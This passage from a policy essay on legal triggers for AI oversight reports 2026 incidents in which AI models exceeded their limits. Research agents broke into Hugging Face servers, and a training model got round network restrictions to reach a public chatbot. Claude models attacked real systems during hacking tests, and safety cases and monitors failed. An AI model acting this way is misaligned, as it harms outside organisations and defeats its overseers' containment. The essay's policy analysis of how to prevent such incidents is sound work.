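If a law requires review at release, a company can avoid review without misreporting anything by keeping the model for its own staff. This becomes more attractive as models get better at AI research, because a model that speeds up the company's own work is very valuable even if nobody outside pays for it.

In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report. Staff were using it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 shows that a model can be useful enough for heavy internal work without being a product. It isn't evidence that Anthropic was avoiding a rule, because the company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release.

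By November the question had become more serious. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described a widening gap between what the models can do and how well people can control them. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the three options employees were debating: keeping future frontier models for internal use, offering narrower products to a limited set of outsiders, or stopping the training of more powerful models.

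Those employees were worried about safety, not looking for a loophole. But a release trigger exempts a model that a company withholds because it is too dangerous, while still requiring review of the weaker models in the same family that the company releases.

Restricting a model to internal use reduces some dangers, since an outsider who wants help with a weapon can't use a model that only employees can reach, unless somebody steals it. But the sources in Faisal's summary said that the strongest models were difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control, even in internal tests. Keeping a model internal doesn't reduce that problem and may make it worse, because a model that writes the company's code and produces training data for its successors has more chances to do damage than one that answers customers' questions.

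California's law covers internal use lightly. A large developer's safety framework must describe how it reviews the risks before it uses a model extensively in-house, and the developer must send the state periodic summaries. The Assembly Privacy Committee (2025) notes that late amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosures and made the summaries confidential. Trade groups still objected that quarterly reports were too frequent and would be a target for hackers. The security concern is reasonable, but confidentiality means that only a few officials can spot a company that never releases its best models.

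A legislature could close the gap by requiring review before a company uses a model internally. It would then need to exempt testing, or developers could not lawfully find out what their models can do. The law could require review before employees outside the testing team begin to rely on the model, or before the model gets permission to change the company's systems. Companies would game this rule too, perhaps by calling ordinary work a test, but they would struggle to hide heavy use from hundreds of their own staff.

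### Adding up the parts

The simplest legal defence against splitting is to count the parts together. California's law counts later training towards a model's compute, as Davis Polk (2025) explains, so a developer gains nothing by dividing one long run into stages. Its $500 million revenue test also applies to a developer "together with its affiliates", according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). Dividing revenue between subsidiaries therefore does not avoid the test, though a partnership in which one independent company trains a model and another sells it might.

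When a regulator can designate models, a company just below the threshold can't be certain that it is exempt. If the European Commission can designate a capable model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, a company gains less by trimming the run to stay under the threshold. But honest companies also lose some certainty, and the regulator needs a source of information about the model.

Besides its compute figure, President Biden's 2023 order had a useful general definition, which covered models that performed very well at seriously dangerous tasks or that somebody "could easily" modify to do so. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a model met this definition even if it had safeguards against misuse, so a developer could not have escaped the definition just by making the model refuse dangerous requests. But the definition was too vague for a company to know whether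 it was covered, so the order relied on the compute figure until officials wrote something more exact.

### Purpose, effect and fines

An anti-avoidance clause tells officials or courts to disregard an arrangement that defeats the law. The diesel cases show two ways to write one. The US agency defines a defeat device by its effect, as anything that "bypasses, defeats, or renders inoperative" a required part of the emission controls, while the English court's reading depends on the device's purpose. The attempt to prove purpose in the English case mostly failed, in a judgment that came nine months after the trial began in October 2025.

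For AI, it would make sense to consider both effect and intent. If an arrangement has the effect of keeping a dangerous model out of review, the model should be reviewed regardless of intent, because a mistake would mean only a few weeks of unnecessary testing. A large fine should require proof that somebody meant to avoid the law.

The size of the fine also matters, because a company facing a small one has little financial reason to avoid the trigger when it could simply break the rule. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. If such a company thought it had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected cost of one violation would be at most $100,000, half the price assumed earlier for a full set of dangerous-capability tests. Damage to its reputation might still deter it from breaking the rule.

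### Employees who know

Misreporting usually works only if several people stay silent, so protecting whistleblowers is one of the cheaper safeguards. California protects employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation.

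The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. But the person who knows that the compute total is wrong may well be an engineer who schedules the chips, or someone in accounts. The Assembly Privacy Committee adds that amendments removed contractors, so the law also doesn't protect outside auditors or people hired to attack a model in tests, who are the most likely to notice weak testing.

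### Checking the compute

Regulators mostly take compute figures on trust. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had no independent technical way to check the training compute that developers report. Ansari also graded 20 possible methods by how close each is to working.

Cloud companies' billing records are usable now and show which chips a customer rented and for how long. They don't cover developers that own their chips, and no single provider has a record of the whole training run if a customer splits it among several. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns of power and network use. It was right 95 per cent of the time in one set of experiments, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

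The most direct method would be a tamper-resistant meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, but they were designed to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so they can't help with the models legislators are worried about today.

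Hidden data centres are a harder problem, though more for treaties between states than for domestic law. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that researchers using public sources had located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The researchers could attribute 15.7 million chips to a particular company, but did not necessarily know where those chips were. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. At the speeds assumed earlier, a training run at a site that size would pass the EU threshold in about three and a half weeks and the American one in about eight months. The 2,600 chips that could reach 10^25 operations in 90 days might fit in a building that satellites miss.

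An American or European company would have to hide such a site from its accountants, landlord and electricity supplier as well. A domestic law that let regulators demand billing and electricity records, with a serious penalty for false ones, would probably stop most under-reporting. It wouldn't reveal a distilled model, because the developer can report its compute truthfully.

### Moving the line instead

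A company can avoid a trigger without gaming it by persuading the legislature to move the threshold. California's SB 53 originally placed its heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised the figure to $500 million as part of a series of changes made "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model trained using more than 10^26 operations would have had to publish a safety framework under the earlier figure, but now has to publish only the basic report.

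The analysis doesn't name anyone who asked for the higher number, and companies and trade groups disagreed about exempting smaller developers. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued in a joint letter that the bill should not depend on developer size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful and potentially risky model. Anthropic, which supported the bill, approved of sparing smaller companies. The trade groups had a good argument for covering more developers, but they were responding to an amendment that covered fewer, and they also asked for gentler penalties and reporting rules.

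Several other amendments made the law easier to game. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, and replaced the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with yearly advice from the Department of Technology. Each change has some defence, since small firms dislike uncertainty and an elected legislature arguably should set a law's scope. Together, though, they left California with a fixed definition and fewer people checking which developers meet it.

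*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, treats which companies the law should cover as a question California still has to settle. Few people know enough to advise on it, and they change employers. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the developers' risk summaries.

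### Whether an AI developer has done it

There seems to be no public case of an AI developer deliberately keeping a model, a user count or its revenue below a legal threshold, but that is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. The American duties are new and light, so developers have had little to gain by avoiding them. Companies also seldom publish their training compute, and a run that ends at 9 × 10^24 operations looks the same whether the developer ran out of money or wanted to avoid oversight by the AI Office.

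The French method wouldn't settle the question yet either. Garicano and colleagues had data on about 200,000 manufacturing firms a year, while only tens of AI models are near a compute threshold. The four models closest to the threshold would all fall just below it by chance about one time in sixteen, and errors in the compute estimates would make the result even less certain.

A legislature could make such a test possible by requiring developers to file a short compute report for any model trained with at least half the threshold amount of compute. Developers would also gain less by stopping just below the threshold, because the regulator would already know about the model and could ask why training ended there.

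## How the triggers perform on known cases

Much of the argument about triggers relies on invented developers and models. This section uses six real cases, most of them from 2026, to test whether each trigger would have applied and whether it would have done so before the danger arose.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced this model on 7 April 2026 and kept it from the public because it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this ability to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access so that they could repair their own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws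 and that Anthropic was adding about 150 more organisations.

According to the system card, early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. The card describes the training data in general terms but doesn't give the training compute.

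Anthropic said that its decision to withhold the model did not stem from the requirements of its capability policy, and it still rated catastrophic risk as low. A statute copied from that policy might therefore have allowed the model to go on general sale.

The US government had no statutory trigger to apply either. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the Trump administration set up voluntary testing, then used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for everyone. Bullock calls the result a de facto licensing regime and complains that the government improvised it from powers not designed for AI, without due process for the company.

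### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was measuring how well they could hack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", but gives no compute figure for either model. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its first statement that it had never intended to release the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

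An agent first reached the internet without permission during training, on 26 May, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed such activity within days. But the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance, and OpenAI let the hacking tests resume. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems a few days later. OpenAI's monitoring triggered an alert on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised access.

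Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a testing partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In one case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

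In August Anthropic found a fourth case, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI reported a similar accident with the same testing partner, and Axios notes that Meta's models had also hacked real systems in tests before release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it took unauthorised actions online.

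Developers run these tests to find dangerous abilities before release, and they switch off some safeguards to see what the underlying model can do. A law requiring such tests would have required the activity in which the harm occurred.

### A second escape in September

OpenAI announced stronger isolation and monitoring on 18 August. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to search for information offline got round the network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in under three months. The known harm was small, although Kahn adds that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may also have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange that weekend.

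A legal trigger might have added little here. OpenAI already knew that its models could do this kind of thing and had prepared a safety case, a structured argument that the training was safe. But the safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to an OpenAI report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It also assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. OpenAI would have satisfied a law that required only a safety case. An outside examiner who attacked the network restrictions might have found the gap. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in October it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training.

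### An open model, a DNA model and a chatbot

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse, and that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Moonshot therefore did what a capability trigger is meant to encourage, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33 per cent. Anyone has been able to download the weights since 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The model's training compute is unknown. If Moonshot used as little as it did for Kimi K2, the model would be well below both the European and the American threshold.

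*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) describes a model that predicts and writes DNA sequences. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released Evo 2 openly with several partners in February 2025. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, that took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, or 22 per cent of the EU threshold and 2 per cent of the American one. The developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, but because the weights are public, somebody could try to add that knowledge through further training. This is the most speculative of the six cases, since the danger is only that a model of this type might one day help somebody design a pathogen.

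The last case is ChatGPT. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after a similar suit by Florida in June. They allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has industry-leading protections for younger users. The alleged harms are the kind that a user threshold is supposed to prevent.

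### Six triggers, six cases

The table below applies each trigger as if it were in force wherever the developer worked. "In time" means that the property was present, and somebody could have checked it, before the danger arose. The criteria are those described earlier: 10^25 and 10^26 operations for compute, tens of millions of users, the EU's list of uses, China's test of whether a service is open to the public, and $1 billion a year in spending on general-purpose AI. The capability trigger is taken to be a law that makes developers test for hacking and for help with weapons.

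| Case | Opinion-shaping capacity | Users | Domain of use | Training compute | Dangerous capabilities | Size of the developer | Where the danger arose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | no | no | no | unknown, probably in time | in time for release | in time | internal use |
| Tests that reached outside systems | no | no | no | unknown, probably in time | late | in time | training and testing |
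| OpenAI's model of 20 September | no | no | no | unknown, probably in time | in time, from earlier models' results | in time | training |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | in time | unknown | no | unknown | in time, if the cut-off was low enough | unknown | release of the weights |
| Evo 2 | no | no | no | no | only with a test made for biology models | no | release of the weights, if at all |
| ChatGPT | in time | late at launch, in time for later versions | no | unknown | no | in time for later versions | public use |

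"Probably in time" is a fairly safe guess about undisclosed figures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under California's law and the EU's systemic-risk class, so the company evidently expects to have some. If the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, a leading company's new model in 2026 would normally take more than 10^26 operations to train. Nobody outside these companies can confirm this, though a compute law would at least have required the companies to report the figures to a regulator.

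The domain-of-use trigger would not have required review in any of these cases, because none of the systems had a listed purpose. The exercises in which models attacked real companies were not products.

The Chinese trigger does better than one might expect because Kimi K3.1 Pro and ChatGPT are both open to the public. But the examination that follows tests content, so a model could pass China's three banks of questions and still be very good at hacking. The compute trigger has the same problem with ChatGPT, since reviewers checking for catastrophic risk would have little reason to look for emotional dependence. "In time" in the table means only that someone would have had to review the system, not that they would have checked for the right problem.

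Size looks like the best trigger, partly because of which cases are on the list. Four of the six involve OpenAI or Anthropic, so any rule that covered those two companies would score well, even one that simply named them. These companies also have the staff to search hundreds of millions of records for incidents, and they published what they found. A small laboratory might still not know that its model broke into someone's server in January.

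The table also contains no harmless systems, so it doesn't show how often a trigger would select them. A trigger that selected every model would be "in time" on every row.

Capability is the only trigger that would have distinguished Mythos Preview from an equally expensive model with mediocre hacking skills. It performs poorly on the cases where tests reached outside systems, because a developer had to run the test to learn how good the model was. By September OpenAI had the summer's record, so a law could have applied the trigger to the new model based on its predecessors, but not if the law required each model's own score first.

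### When a review would have had to happen

In three of the six cases, the danger arose before any outsider had access to the model. A review at release would have come late in two of these and would never have happened in the third, the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI had no plans to release that model. For Mythos Preview, a review at release would have been early enough to protect against criminals using the model, but six weeks too late to prevent anything the model might have done inside Anthropic.

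California's quarterly summaries of internal risks would not have closed the gap. The Hugging Face incident took less than eight weeks from the first unauthorised access to the alarm, so it could have begun and ended between two reports. Even a report in late June might not have mentioned it, because the people who needed to recognise the danger didn't.

Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even if no outsider ever uses it, and they want auditors to examine internal use, security and decision-making as well as the models. The July case supports them, because the early warning was lost between two groups of employees, and a test of the finished model wouldn't have revealed that.

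If a capability test can itself do damage, somebody has to check the containment before the first test runs. The check covers whether the test machines can reach the internet, whether anybody is watching the logs, and who has the authority to stop the run, so it doesn't require knowing what the model can do. Anthropic thinks that checking every possible internet connection in advance and monitoring the tests live would have helped to expose its partner's mistake sooner. This would have taken far less work than reviewing 141,006 test runs afterwards, as the company had to do.

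The check has to come so early that only compute and the developer's size are available to trigger it. That timing is a better argument for using them than any claim that they measure danger. If they select a harmless model, an engineer spends at most a few days looking at network settings.

The nearest thing to a review before wide internal use is Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview, which lasted only 24 hours. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents with the model involved earlier internal versions, though it isn't clear how many a longer review would have prevented. Anthropic also concedes that it found oversights late in its evaluations that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do.

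More time wouldn't catch every failure, because some appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks, saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, then paused access and wrote new tests. A law that banned all internal use until the tests were complete would have prevented the company from discovering these failures. It would make more sense to allow a small, closely watched trial and require the review before wider use within the company.

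OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards earlier when the danger is more severe. A model with a "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. A statute could do the same, but developers would then have to recognise a critical capability before training is finished. The early signs in the training of Mythos Preview suggest that this is sometimes possible.

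Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before publishing the weights on 4 November. During that time, a regulator could have tested the finished model and, if the results were bad, asked the company to keep the weights private. After publication, no order to Moonshot could recall the downloaded copies.

Emergency powers are a poor substitute for an early trigger. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in, members of the House proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). That power could have stopped OpenAI's agents only if someone in government had known about them.

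### A filter and then a test

No single trigger covers all six cases. Bommasani and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that a single threshold metric is inadequate because AI systems pose such different risks. The usual proposal is to combine triggers, and a worked example with invented numbers shows the benefit.

Suppose developers finish 1,000 models in a year and 10 of them are dangerous. A full capability test costs $200,000, as assumed earlier, and catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the harmless ones. A compute filter passes 40 models on to the test, 8 of them dangerous. Officials then designate another 20 specialised models, such as biology models, and 1 of these is dangerous.

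| Design | Models tested | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Cost of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every model | 1,000 | 9 | 99 | $200 million |
| Compute filter, then test | 40 | 7.2 | 3.2 | $8 million |
| Filter and designation, then test | 60 | 8.1 | 5.1 | $12 million |

The fractions are averages over many such years. With the filter alone, the regulator catches 1.8 fewer dangerous models and avoids almost 96 false alarms. When every model takes the test, only 9 of the 108 flagged models are dangerous, so a flagged model is still probably harmless. With the filter, about 7 in 10 flagged models are dangerous, which gives officials a much stronger case for holding back a product or persuading a court to do so.

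The tenth dangerous model is among the 940 untested ones. Testing them all would cost $188 million and cause about 94 more false alarms. Using the $2,000 automated screen described earlier would be cheaper. If it found every dangerous model and wrongly flagged a tenth of the rest, about 95 of the 940 would go on to the full test. The screen and the extra tests would cost about $21 million, for 0.9 more catches and about 9 more false alarms. The lower limit for property damage in California's definition of catastrophic risk is $1 billion. If catching a dangerous model prevents harm of that size, the $21 million is worth spending as long as the model would otherwise have had more than about a 2.3 per cent chance of causing it.

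The result depends heavily on the assumption that the filter catches 8 of the 10 dangerous models. Suppose training becomes more efficient, the legislature leaves the threshold alone, and 4 of those 8 fall below it while the filter still sends 40 models to the test. The test then catches an average of 3.6 dangerous models, and half of the models it flags are harmless. Whether this happens depends on how well compute continues to predict capability. The test's assumed accuracy of 90 per cent is also generous, because it is hard to show that a model lacks an ability.

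Timing matters about as much as accuracy, and a mediocre test could easily be more useful than an excellent one run three months later. If 3 of the 8 dangerous models cause harm during training, testing or internal use, a test at release can prevent harm from only the other 5, so the filter design catches 4.5 in time instead of 7.2.

### Who finds the specialised models

Designation is good value only if the regulator has enough information to pick out dangerous models. In the example, it adds 0.9 catches for $4 million, assuming officials can pick 20 models of which 1 is dangerous. If they picked 20 at random from the 960 that the filter didn't pass, they would include 0.04 dangerous models on average, and the reviews would hardly be worth doing.

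Evo 2's developers published its number of parameters and the amount of training data, so anyone could work out the training compute in a minute. A company designing proteins for its own drug programme would have no reason to publish either figure.

The EU's power to designate models probably doesn't cover Evo 2, because it applies only to general-purpose models and Evo 2 writes DNA. President Biden's order would have covered Evo 2 automatically, since training it took about 22 times the order's compute threshold for biological models. But the order was no longer in force when Evo 2 came out.

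Brundage and colleagues run into the same difficulty with their definition of frontier AI, which covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. It would very likely include Kimi K3.1 Pro, regardless of its compute, since the model led the open-weight models on one independent index in early December. But the definition leaves out narrow models with one dangerous skill. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest several thresholds, any one of which would be sufficient. One would cover general ability and the others particular kinds of risk. A legislature could write a threshold for biology and let the regulator designate anything nobody had anticipated.

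They also suggest letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions to reduce pointless audits. In the example, if officials looked briefly at the 40 models above the compute filter and correctly excused 16 of the 32 harmless ones, they would save $3.2 million in tests and avoid an average of 1.6 false alarms. Wrongly excusing one dangerous model would mean 0.9 fewer catches on average. Exemptions are therefore worthwhile for obvious cases, such as a slightly updated version of a model that has already passed, but officials shouldn't use them to clear a backlog.

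### Anthropic's joint thresholds

A single definition can also combine all the triggers. Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would have covered companies whose frontier models met a combination of thresholds for computing power, computing cost, evaluation performance, annual revenue and research spending. A minimum for either revenue or research spending would have exempted start-ups and very small companies.

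The outline leaves open how the thresholds combine. If a company has to meet all of them, each added threshold can only shrink the group covered. Suppose a revenue floor removes 10 of the 40 models above the compute filter, 1 of them dangerous. The test then catches 6.3 dangerous models instead of 7.2, with 2.3 false alarms instead of 3.2, and saves $2 million. Catching fewer dangerous models may be acceptable in exchange for sparing ten young companies, but the loss grows if small companies get better at building powerful models cheaply. Evo 2 would still be excluded because of its compute, and Kimi K3.1 Pro might be too.

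Evaluation performance fits badly into such a definition because of the circularity described earlier. The same properties work better in sequence, with compute and spending determining who must test and the results determining what happens next. This is the filter design with an exemption for small companies.

The duties in the 2025 proposal were fairly light and included no outside examination of the model. Before deploying a model, a covered company would have to write a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and confirm that it had put the framework into practice. At deployment, it would publish a summary of its tests. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations after giving the company 30 days to fix them.

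The proposal would have done little in the cases from 2026. Its duties applied at deployment, so a model that escaped during a test would have escaped before the company had to confirm anything. It also defined catastrophic risk as threats from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious harm from models acting autonomously against their developers' and users' wishes. The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the second kind. A criminal who used a model like Mythos Preview to attack a hospital would fit neither, because the model would be doing what its user wanted. The following April, Anthropic withheld a model mainly because of that danger.
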